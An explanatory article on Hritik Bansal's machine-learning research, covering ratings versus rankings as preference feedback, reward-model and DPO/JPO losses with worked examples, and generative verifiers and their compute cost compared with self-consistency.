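# Hritik Bansal's research on preference feedback and generative verifiers

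## Hritik Bansal and the reward models he studies

Hritik Bansal is a machine-learning researcher who studies how the source and form of training data affect what an AI model learns. Much of his work concerns large language models, which developers train first to predict the next word of a text and then to follow instructions. The second stage often relies on judgments of the model's answers, in which a person or another AI model scores an answer or says which of two is better. Bansal has examined how these judgments change with the way researchers ask for them. He has also worked on reward models, which learn to score answers so that people don't have to judge each one.

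Bansal helped teach a probability course at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi in spring 2020, and by autumn 2021 he was teaching calculus at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The CSAuthors bibliography *Hritik Bansal* lists at least 43 papers between 2019 and 2025, and no doctoral thesis. The earliest papers are about diagnosing Parkinson's disease from handwriting and how neural networks handle grammar. Underline's speaker profile *Hritik Bansal* describes him as a UCLA graduate student working on machine learning for "language, vision, and climate".

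His co-authors include two UCLA computer scientists, Kai-Wei Chang and Aditya Grover. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) lists him at both UCLA and Google DeepMind. He then worked on *HoneyBee* (Bansal, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, though the paper's March 2026 version still gives a UCLA email address for him. Apart from papers, his public record is mostly talks, such as "Dissecting Human Preferences for Human-AI Alignment", which he gave in 2024 at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

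*HoneyBee*, a study of models that answer questions about images, is a good example of how Bansal works. Earlier teams had changed their questions, training methods and solution-writing models all at once, so nobody could tell which change had helped. To isolate the effect of the questions, Bansal and colleagues took them from several existing datasets, had a single model write step-by-step solutions to all of them, and trained the same small models on similar amounts of data from each dataset. The choice of dataset alone moved average accuracy by up to 4%. Putting a description of the image before the solution and mixing in reasoning problems without images both helped a good deal, but several other plausible improvements to the data did not beat the unmodified version.

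The differences were much larger in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a project on AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Bansal is one of its fifty authors. The team tried 95 sources of training tasks, with 10,000 examples from each. On a set of 100 software-repair problems, the model trained on the top-ranked source solved about 32%, and the model trained on the bottom-ranked source solved none. The standard errors were about two points or less, so chance cannot explain the gap. For general work in a computer terminal, questions from a help forum for computer users were a better source than the one that was best for software repair. A mixture of the top four sources gave the best balance. The team also found that the model with the highest test scores is not necessarily the best teacher for another model.

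Bansal studies both human and AI judgments in his papers on feedback and reward models. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compares ratings and rankings of the same answers. Later papers in the CSAuthors list cover preferences between answers to different instructions, and verifiers, which are reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct. His other work covers training data from weaker models, repairing poisoned image-text models, and evaluation by private data vendors. Most of this work assumes the reader knows something about how developers turn a raw language model into an assistant.

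### Fine-tuning and feedback

After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, and the continuation of a question is often not an answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example answers, raising the probability it assigns to each word of them. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the words of a three-word answer. The probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is −log 0.36, or about 1.02 (all logarithms here are natural). If training raises the first probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.43.

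*Peering Through Preferences* started with Alpaca-7B, which its developers made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B on 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers.

SFT has two drawbacks. It requires someone to supply good answers, and it gives the model only answers to imitate, with no worse ones for contrast. Judging answers is usually easier than writing them, so developers have the fine-tuned model produce several answers to each new instruction and ask an annotator, human or AI, to assess them.

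In a rating protocol, the annotator scores one answer at a time, from 1 to 7 in Bansal's study. In a ranking protocol, the annotator sees two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one or calls them equal. A rating gives some indication of how good an answer is, but it can be hard to decide whether a Shakespearean poem about roses deserves a 5 or a 6. Picking the better of two poems is easier, but the choice doesn't show how much better it is.

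### Two losses for a reward model

A reward model takes an instruction and an answer and returns a single number. It is usually a language model whose output layer produces a score instead of the next word. Bansal and colleagues built theirs from Alpaca-7B and used a different loss for each kind of feedback.

For ratings, they first rescaled each score to lie between 0 and 1. Call the rescaled rating a′ and the model's output f(x, y). The loss is the squared error

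(σ(f(x, y)) − a′)²

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose an annotator gives an answer 6 out of 7. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 6 turns this into 0.833. If the reward model outputs 0.5, the sigmoid gives 0.622, and the loss is (0.622 − 0.833)², or about 0.044. If training moves the output to 1.5, the sigmoid gives 0.818 and the loss drops to about 0.0002. The model has nearly reproduced the rating.

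For rankings there is no target number to reproduce, only a preferred answer and a rejected one. A different model, g, scores both, and the loss is

−log σ(g(x, preferred) − g(x, rejected))

If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected answer scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.690, which one can read as the model's estimated probability that the annotator would choose the preferred answer, and the loss is −log 0.690, or about 0.37. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −0.8 and the loss is about 1.17. If the model gives both answers the same score, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

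The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. A score of 1.2 from this kind of model therefore has meaning only when compared with the score of another answer to the same instruction. A score from the ratings model, by contrast, can be converted back into an approximate rating.

Before training on rankings, Bansal and colleagues dropped every pair that the annotator had called equal, because such a pair has no preferred answer to put into the formula. But two answers that both received a 6 can still be used in the ratings loss, where each is an example of an answer rated 6.

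In practice, developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information, according to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training with human feedback. Many collection forms ask how strongly the annotator prefers one answer, on a scale from "much better" to "much worse", but developers often reduce the response to a plain choice before training the reward model. Human judgments are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and says that many new teams, as of 2026, use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Where a computer can check the result, as in much of mathematics, developers can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one without an annotator.

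### Putting preferences to use

The simplest way to use a reward model is Best-of-n, in which the language model generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the output. For example, the instruction might be "Name the capital of Australia", with n equal to 3.

| Sampled answer | Reward-model score |
|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 0.7 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 1.1 |
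| "Sydney." | −0.9 |

Best-of-3 returns the full sentence. Because the method uses only the order of the scores, it works equally well with a reward model trained on ratings or on rankings. Best-of-n also leaves the language model unchanged, so researchers can have two reward models choose from the same pool of answers and attribute any difference in the results to those choices. Bansal and colleagues used it with n = 64.

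The system must write 64 answers to deliver one, and it also inherits the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrated long, confident answers and gave 1.4 to a fluent paragraph about Sydney, Best-of-3 would return that paragraph. A larger n gives the language model more chances to produce such an answer.

The alternative is to change the language model. One option is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced another option, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in 2023. It has the same goal but trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

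DPO needs two copies of the model. Training updates one of them, which gives an answer the probability p(y | x). The other, the reference model, stays frozen, usually as it was after SFT, and gives the same answer the probability q(y | x). The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β · [log p(preferred | x) − log q(preferred | x)] − β · [log p(rejected | x) − log q(rejected | x)])

This is the same ranking loss, but it replaces the reward model's score with β times the change in an answer's log-probability due to training.

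The substitution comes from a result about reinforcement learning. Suppose the aim is to earn a high reward r(x, y) while paying a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the reference model. The best possible model then gives each answer a probability proportional to q(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(p(y | x) / q(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) would be very hard to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the instruction, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another answer to the same instruction.

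A small example shows what the reference model does. Let β be 0.1, and suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected answer −18. The rejected answer is more probable, perhaps only because it is shorter. At the start of training the two copies are identical, so both brackets are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then moves the preferred answer up to −18 and the rejected answer down to −21. The changes are +2 and −3, a difference of 5, which multiplied by β gives 0.5. The loss is now −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47.

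DPO therefore scores each answer by how much its probability has changed from the reference model's. Without that baseline, the loss would compare the raw probabilities of the two answers, which depend heavily on length and wording. With a larger β, a smaller change from the reference model is enough to reach the same loss. But the loss does not require the preferred answer to become more likely. If its log-probability fell by 1 while that of the rejected answer fell by 6, the difference would still be 5 and the loss would still be 0.47.

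### Measuring the result

Researchers usually measure whether any of this has helped by reporting a win rate. They give the new system instructions that it did not see in training, and a judge compares each answer with a reference answer, typically from another model. Bansal and colleagues took their reference answers from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the new system wins, with ties usually counted as half a win. Four wins, three ties and three losses make 5.5 out of 10, or 55%. Counting ties as losses would give 40%, so two win rates are comparable only if ties are counted the same way in both.

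They also need a fair number of comparisons. With 500 instructions and a true win rate of 40%, chance alone can move the measured rate by about four percentage points in either direction.

The judge can use either rankings, choosing between the two answers after seeing them together, or ratings, scoring each answer separately so that the higher score wins. If the new system's answer and the reference answer both get a 6, the result is a tie, even though a judge who saw them side by side might have clearly preferred one.

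## Ratings, rankings and comparisons across instructions

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal and colleagues measured how often ratings and rankings of the same answers disagree. They call this disagreement feedback inconsistency. To detect it, they turned each pair of ratings into a preference for the higher-rated answer, or a tie, and compared this with the preference annotators gave when ranking the same pair.

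Alpaca-7B wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo rated and ranked them, which produced 42,000 pairs with both kinds of feedback. The team also hired 26 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge 500 of the pairs. Thirteen rated single answers and the other thirteen ranked pairs. Four people judged each item, and the main analysis combined the judgments of three.

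### How often the protocols disagree

The human results, as shares of the 500 pairs, were:

| | Rankings: equal | Rankings: answer 1 | Rankings: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: answer 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: answer 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The protocols agree in the three cells on the diagonal, which add up to 40.6%. This is the source of the paper's headline finding that ratings and rankings disagree about 60% of the time. (The introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the tables have these figures the other way round.)

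Most of that 60% comes from ties. In 45% of pairs, one protocol gives a tie and the other gives a winner. In another 14.2%, they give opposite winners. Among pairs where both give a winner, they disagree about 34% of the time.

Agreement is still weak, because some of it would occur by chance. The ratings came out equal in 40.8% of pairs and the rankings in 30.9%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would come out equal in 0.408 × 0.309, or 12.6%, of pairs. The same calculation gives 9.3% for answer 1 and 11.1% for answer 2, for a total of about 33%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

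(0.406 − 0.330) / (1 − 0.330) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

It is harder to tell how much of this disagreement is due to the protocols, since people who use the same protocol also disagree. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rankings with the majority view of three others, agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table above the same way gives 40.6 + 45/2, or about 63%. By this measure, switching from rankings to ratings caused no more disagreement than switching to another person. The comparison is imperfect because one person's judgment is noisier than the combined judgment of three, which could hide some effect of the protocol.

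GPT-3.5-Turbo did both the rating and the ranking, and its results showed the same pattern of disagreement as people's. This is the best evidence against attributing the human disagreement to differences in taste between the people who rated and those who ranked. The model's ratings and rankings agreed in 42% of pairs. Chance alone would give about 38%, because the model produced more ties than people did, and its kappa is about 0.06. When neither method produced a tie, the two favored opposite responses 38% of the time. The ratings and rankings of GPT-4, a stronger model, disagreed in 50% of pairs, with a margin of error of about four points.

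A tie meant something different for the AI than for the human annotators. People could choose "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", while the ranking prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo allowed only two choices. The researchers gave the model each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. So in the 47.1% of AI rankings marked "equal", the order of the answers decided the outcome. The AI results show that inconsistency can arise without a change of annotator, but they can't show how much of the human disagreement came from using separate groups of annotators.

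People's ratings and rankings disagreed partly because the answers were close in quality. All five answers came from the same model, and about 80% of answers received ratings above 4. The ratings of the two answers being compared differed by an average of 1.58 points when ratings and rankings picked the same winner, and by 1.28 when they picked opposite winners.

Bansal and colleagues also suggest that annotators look for different things under each protocol, but their evidence is thin. According to the abstract, people rate "denser" answers higher but favour accuracy when comparing two answers. In the paper's worked example, the opposite happened. The instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words using the word "peeling". One answer was a short question about who is better at peeling oranges, and the other was a long story about sharing an orange. Neither contained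 a blank. Two of the three rankers chose the story, one of them because the short question was "kind of boring in comparison". The raters gave the story a 2 for ignoring the instructions and the short question a 4.

### Evaluating with the other protocol

The researchers then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 candidate answers, and judges compared its pick with DaVinci-003's answer.

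When people judged by ranking, the base model had a win rate of 33.9%. The ratings reward model raised this to 39.2% and the rankings reward model to 45.1%, a gain of 11.2 points. When people judged by rating, the ratings model gained 5 points and the rankings model 4.3. Each evaluation protocol favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback, which Bansal and colleagues call evaluation inconsistency.

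The human results support only half of that description. The rankings model led by 5.9 points when people ranked the answers, while the ratings model led by 0.7 points when people rated them, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance with 553 instructions. The apparent benefit of the rankings model clearly fell by more than half when people rated its answers instead of ranking them.

The full reversal is easier to see in another experiment, in which the team built new reward models from RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, and used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge.

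| Training data for the reward model | Win rate, judged by rankings | Win rate, judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Ratings converted to pairs | 45% | 46% |

The last row is a control for the training method, which might have caused the reversal because the ratings and rankings models normally use different loss functions. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences and trained on them with the same loss as the rankings. The resulting model still did better than the rankings model when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged by rating, and worse when it judged by ranking. The conversion also discarded the 57.4% of pairs with equal ratings, but a shortage of data would not explain why this model won under one protocol and lost under the other.

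GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both the training labels and the judgments in this table, so a reward model could have learned quirks of GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings or rankings that have little to do with quality. The human rankings don't have this problem. The effect also shrank to about one point in each direction when the team fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on the selected answers instead of using Best-of-64.

### Later comparisons of ratings and rankings

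Bansal's paper does not establish which protocol is more accurate. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily irrelevant style can mislead AI judges. They recorded which of two answers each of four judges preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when judges compared the answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

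Scores might flip less often because they are too coarse to register small differences. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also tested answers whose quality they could check against formatting rules in the instructions. When both answers followed all the rules, separate scores produced a tie in 85% to 93% of cases, compared with 2% to 7% for direct comparison. When one answer broke some of the rules and sounded assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, while separate scores stayed about as accurate as before. At least on this task, then, coarseness alone does not explain why scores were more stable.

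Ties are a problem, however, when the aim is to select the best answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes an AI judge that gave identical scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. With four answers to choose from, the top score was almost always shared, so the scores gave little basis for a Best-of-n selection. Direct comparison recovered preferences that the ties had hidden. The right protocol therefore depends partly on the answers, because a forced choice is useful when they differ in quality but can suggest a difference when there is none.

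*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative later test of human judgments. Its annotators saw two answers together, rated each one, and then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. This is much closer agreement than in Bansal's study, which suggests that a good part of the 60% disagreement he found came from using separate annotators and showing the answers separately. The correlation may overstate the natural agreement, though, because people who have just rated two answers may want to choose consistently, and because the researchers dropped the 10% of items on which annotators differed most.

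Ratings missed some preferences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In Bansal's human data, the equivalent figure is 67%.

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings and rankings of the same answers. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the best ratings model got 93.0% and the best rankings model trained from scratch got 92.7%. The rankings model needed a loss that gave more weight to strong preferences to reach this score, and the ordinary ranking loss, which ignores strength, led to 91.5%. Training first on ratings and then on rankings gave 93.7%, so each kind of feedback seems to contain information that the other lacks.

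Other work supports the idea that close pairs cause much of the disagreement. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted conflicts between scores and comparisons as Bansal did, including cases where only one of the two gave a tie. They found conflicts in 24% of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B and 28% for GPT-4o, while Bansal found 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The two studies used different prompts and rating scales, but the newer one also used answers from many models of varying ability. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for scores out of 100 instead of 5, and averaging those scores weighted by the probability it gave each one, lowered its conflict rate from 23% to 15%.

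In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), AI judges compared texts that people had already graded, and their verdicts were inconsistent mainly when the texts were similar in quality. Judges with many inconsistent verdicts were not necessarily worse at ranking the texts correctly overall. A judge that is inconsistent on Alpaca's similar answers may therefore still be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

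It also matters whether AI judges are less consistent than the people they replace. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that language models' preferences depend on how researchers phrase the question, and proposes asking people the same questions. Bansal's figures of 42% agreement for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 40.6% for people are an early comparison of this kind, although the different meanings of a tie make them less comparable than they look.

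### Preferences between different instructions

All the rankings discussed so far compare answers to the same instruction. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) asked whether annotators could also compare answers to different instructions. To give what they call a joint preference, an annotator sees two instructions, each with one answer, and decides which answer responds better to its own instruction.

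In one example, a user's dog keeps scratching but has no fleas. One answer recommends a visit to the vet, and the other suggests that the dog has dry skin and needs a bath. The annotator preferred the vet. A second user wants chili recipes. One answer asks what kind of chili, and the other claims to have no cooking experience but also to be programmed to answer cooking questions. The annotator preferred the first. Ordinary rankings don't show which of the two losing answers, the bath or the confused refusal, is better. When people compared them directly, they preferred the bath because it at least answered the question.

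Comparisons across instructions are plentiful because any answer can be paired with any other. A dataset of 11,800 instructions with one answer each has about 70 million possible pairs. These comparisons also don't require anyone to write a second answer to the same instruction, which is an advantage in languages with little data.

The researchers collected joint preferences from ChatGPT and from people, using summaries of Reddit posts and answers to requests for help. When both responses had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, annotators picked a winner 71% of the time. The choices weren't necessarily reliable. Two people agreed on 62% of joint preferences between summaries of different posts, compared with 69% when both summaries were of the same post. For the requests for help, the figures were 68.8% and 70.1%.

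When annotators compared an answer that had won its original comparison with one that had lost its own, they preferred the earlier loser in 19% of cases and called a tie in 28%. The earlier loser can be the better answer if it narrowly lost to another good answer while the winner beat a terrible one.

### The joint loss

DPO can't use these judgments as it stands, because it compares two answers to one instruction. Bansal and colleagues extended it to Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), which they first called DOVE. Suppose annotators prefer answer y₁ to instruction x₁ over answer y₂ to instruction x₂. As before, p is the model in training and q is the frozen reference model. The loss is

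−log σ(β · [log p(x₁, y₁) − log q(x₁, y₁)] − β · [log p(x₂, y₂) − log q(x₂, y₂)])

The paper prints the formula without the minus sign at the front. Minimising that version would train the model to favour the rejected pair.

The difference from DPO is that p(x, y) is the probability of the instruction and the answer together. It splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

Let Δ be the change in a log-probability due to training, so that Δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x), and likewise for Δ(y | x). The loss becomes

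−log σ(β · [Δ(y₁ | x₁) − Δ(y₂ | x₂)] + β · [Δ(x₁) − Δ(x₂)])

If the two instructions are the same, Δ(x₁) equals Δ(x₂), the second bracket is zero, and what remains is the DPO loss.

The instruction terms also solve a mathematical problem. The constant Z(x) cancels in DPO, but it generally differs between two instructions and so would not cancel here. If the instruction is treated as part of the text that the model generates, the best possible model gives each instruction-answer pair a probability proportional to q(x, y) · e^(r(x, y)/β). The constant is then the same for all pairs, so it cancels in every comparison.

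The drawback is that the model can reduce the loss without improving its answers. In the earlier DPO example, with β = 0.1 and changes of +2 and −3 in the answers' log-probabilities, the loss was about 0.47. If the log-probability of the preferred pair's instruction also rises by 1 and that of the other instruction falls by 1, the loss drops to −log σ(0.7), or about 0.40. With the dog and chili pairs, the model would partly be learning to expect questions about dogs rather than chili.

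### Results

To test JPO, the team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, and then trained it further on ChatGPT's preferences. DPO used the ordinary preferences, while JPO used these and a similar number of joint preferences. They also tried KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. ChatGPT then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers from the datasets.

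| Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, requests for help |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on requests for help. Its lead over KTO on summaries was only 1.5 points. Results varied considerably between training runs, and on summaries the three JPO runs ranged from 68.7% to 75.3% and the DPO runs from 64.8% to 69.4%.

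JPO also had about twice as many preferences as DPO in this comparison, so the researchers trained it on an equal mix of ordinary and joint preferences, with the same total as DPO. Its win rate on summaries was 71.9%, 4.2 points ahead of DPO, so the extra data explains little of the gain on that task. Training on joint preferences alone gave 71.7%, and increasing their number from 4,000 to 9,000 changed the win rate by less than a point.

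A more serious weakness is that ChatGPT both labelled the training data and judged the results. All three methods learned from its preferences, so the gains over SFT may partly reflect those preferences, and JPO may have learned them more thoroughly. On the other hand, the judge compared answers to the same instruction, as in DPO's training data, so any advantage from training on the same kind of comparison should have gone to DPO. Human judgments of the final models would be better evidence.

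On AlpacaEval 2, a broader test, JPO led DPO by 1.8 points. For this experiment, the team paired answers that had won under one instruction with answers that had lost under another, rather than collecting new joint preferences. They assumed that the winner was always better, but in the team's own data, annotators often disagreed with that assumption.

Some comparisons may also make little sense. Bansal and colleagues give the example of comparing an answer about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi, which requires an annotator to weigh helpfulness against harm. They suggest limiting joint preferences to similar instructions.

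In *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, Kim and Yoon (2026) developed a related method, JoMPO, for models that answer questions about images. They do not cite Bansal's work. They trained on about 5,000 pairs of similar images. Each pair has a shared question and a suitable answer for each image. For example, one image might show one flower and the other might show two flowers.

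The JoMPO loss has four terms. Two are DPO losses, which train the model to prefer "one" for the first picture and "two" for the second. The other two hold the answer fixed and vary the image, training the model to favour the answer most with the matching picture, less with no picture, and least with the wrong one. Like JPO, JoMPO compares answers across different inputs, but it uses only the probability of the answer, not the probability of the input.

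JoMPO reduced the share of image descriptions that mentioned objects not in the picture from 55.7% to 12.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image-text model. DPO on the same data reduced it to 28.3%. JoMPO also improved the model's results on five of six tests of general and visual ability. The exception was ScienceQA, where accuracy fell from 68.5% to 63.7%. Many ScienceQA questions do not depend on an image.

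## Verifiers that write out their reasoning before scoring

The reward models described so far read an answer and immediately output a score. They can miss a single mistake in the middle of a long calculation, because the wrong solution looks almost the same as the right one. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write out a check of each solution before scoring it.

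Lunjun Zhang led the project and ran almost all the experiments. The paper lists Bansal and Arian Hosseini as core contributors, and all three were interns at Google at the time. Bansal was responsible for one of the test tasks, in which a model sorts words alphabetically, and helped set up the evaluations and a comparison with DPO. The results date from 2024 and come from small verifiers, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

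### Using a word as a score

The usual kind of verifier is discriminative, which means that researchers train a language model as a classifier. It reads a problem x and a solution y and outputs a number, which the sigmoid turns into a score r between 0 and 1. The loss is

−log r if the solution is correct

−log(1 − r) if the solution is incorrect

A score of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of about 0.11 for a correct solution and 2.30 for an incorrect one.

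A generative verifier, or GenRM, keeps the language model's ordinary output of words. The researchers add a question after the solution and use SFT to train the model to continue with "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes":

r(x, y) = p("Yes" | x, y, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?")

On its own, this changes little. Once the model gives almost all its probability to "Yes" and "No", p("No") is about 1 − p("Yes"), and the loss is nearly the same as the classifier's. In the experiments, this simple version did about as well as the discriminative verifier or slightly better.

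The larger benefit comes from having the model write out its reasoning before it scores. GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought") receives the prompt "Let's verify step by step", writes a check v, and then answers the question. Its score is p("Yes" | x, y, v, question). In a conference talk, Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that "LLMs need tokens to think, even for verification". A classifier has to produce its score in a single pass, while a model that writes a check can use the results of earlier steps in later ones.

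The checks are random samples, so two checks of the same solution can disagree. GenRM-CoT therefore writes K of them and averages the scores:

r(x, y) = (1/K) · Σ p("Yes" | x, y, vᵢ, question)

If three checks give scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the final score is their average, 0.6. Zhang and colleagues normally used 32 checks (K = 32). Running a discriminative verifier 32 times would not help, because it returns the same score every time.

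In one example, a man named Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He pays $10 a month for Netflix and also takes Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% discount for buying both. The solution being scored mistakenly takes 20% off $10 instead of $20, which gives a bundle price of $8 and savings of 60 − 18 = $42. The discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. GenRM-CoT calculated that the bundle costs $16, so Tim now pays $26 and saves $34, and it gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

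### Training the verifier

GenRM learns to solve problems as well as to check them. Its loss is

L = L_verify + λ · L_solve

where L_verify is the SFT loss on verdicts, including the written checks if there are any, and L_solve is the SFT loss on correct solutions. The constant λ sets the weight of solving, and was 1/4 for school maths. Adding the second term improved verification on every task, though too much of it made verification worse. Learning to write checks also made the model better at producing solutions.

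Good checks to train on are harder to find than good solutions. For school maths, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, write the checks. Keeping only those that reach the right verdict still leaves many bad ones, because a model that guesses will be right half the time. They therefore also showed Gemini a reference solution with the correct final answer, which made the faulty step easier to find, and then filtered the checks by verdict. They also dropped every solution for which half or more of the checks disagreed with the automatic answer checker.

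A 7-billion-parameter verifier reached 91.7% on the school maths test when the checks it was trained on were written using reference solutions, compared with 87.8% when they were not. The verifier is not given the reference solutions in training or in use. But its training checks compare each step with an "Expected Answer", and in the published examples the verifier writes such lines too, so in effect it often solves the problem again and compares the results.

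### Results and baselines

The team tested the verifiers by Best-of-n on three kinds of problem:

- Two string tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters. The verifiers trained on lists of two to four words and faced longer lists in the test. The share of problems solved rose from 5% to 45.3%.
- GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With 16 solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro to choose from, the share rose from 73% to 93.4%.
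- MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The verifiers trained only on GSM8K, and with 32 solutions the share rose from 28% to 44.6%.

The starting figures appear to be the accuracy of a single sampled solution, with no verifier. The gains therefore combine the effect of sampling more solutions with the effect of choosing well among them. The results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, allow a fairer comparison:

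| MMLU subject | One solution | Discriminative verifier | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' preprint gives the last row as a rise from 37.9% to 53.5%, but the discriminative verifier accounts for 12.1 of those 15.6 points. GenRM-CoT's advantage over the discriminative verifier is between 0.5 and 3.5 points, and is largest on the harder subjects. GenRM-CoT also helped more on MATH than on the easier GSM8K. On GSM8K, it needed only about a sixth fewer solutions than its rivals to reach the same accuracy, while on MATH it needed about 5 solutions to match the discriminative verifier's accuracy with 32.

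On the string tasks, GenRM-CoT scored 45.3%. A perfect verifier would not have scored much higher, because the small model that wrote the solutions often produced no correct one to choose. These tasks are unusually favourable, since a program can write flawless checks for the verifier to learn from.

Training the verifiers also mattered. Researchers often skip this step and ask an existing model to judge, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.0 Pro, again with 32 written checks per solution, and it did worse than their much smaller trained verifiers.

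### The cost of checking

Counting only solutions understates the compute GenRM-CoT uses. Generating 16 solutions and checking each one 32 times produces 16 × 33 = 528 pieces of text. If checks and solutions are equally long, the same compute could generate 528 solutions with no checks. Self-consistency could then pick the most common final answer among them without a verifier.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two methods at equal cost. They used the same model to solve and to verify, and measured the cost of S solutions with V checks each as

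C = S · (1 + tV)

where t is the length of a check relative to a solution. Self-consistency has V = 0, so its cost is just S. For their trained verifiers they set t = 2, because the checks tended to be longer than the solutions, which brings the cost of the example above to 16 × 65 = 1,040.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, generated solutions to 128 problems from MATH. A copy fine-tuned on checks written by GPT-4o verified the solutions. When only the number of solutions was counted, the verifier matched self-consistency with a quarter as many. With equal computation, self-consistency was better over most of the range tested. The verifier needed 8 times as much computation to match it, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%.

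Self-consistency stopped improving at around 128 solutions, by which point the most common answer rarely changes. The verifier's best result costs about as much as 256 solutions with 32 checks each, or 256 × 65 = 16,640 units. Other models and tests gave the same pattern:

| Model and test | Compute needed to match self-consistency | Compute for the larger gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
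| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

AIME problems are harder than most in MATH. QwQ-32B was trained to reason at length before answering. The two largest models checked solutions without any special training.

Self-consistency does better at low budgets in every row, so that finding is firmer than the gains at high budgets. Those gains are small and based on few problems, since 3.8% of 128 problems is about five.

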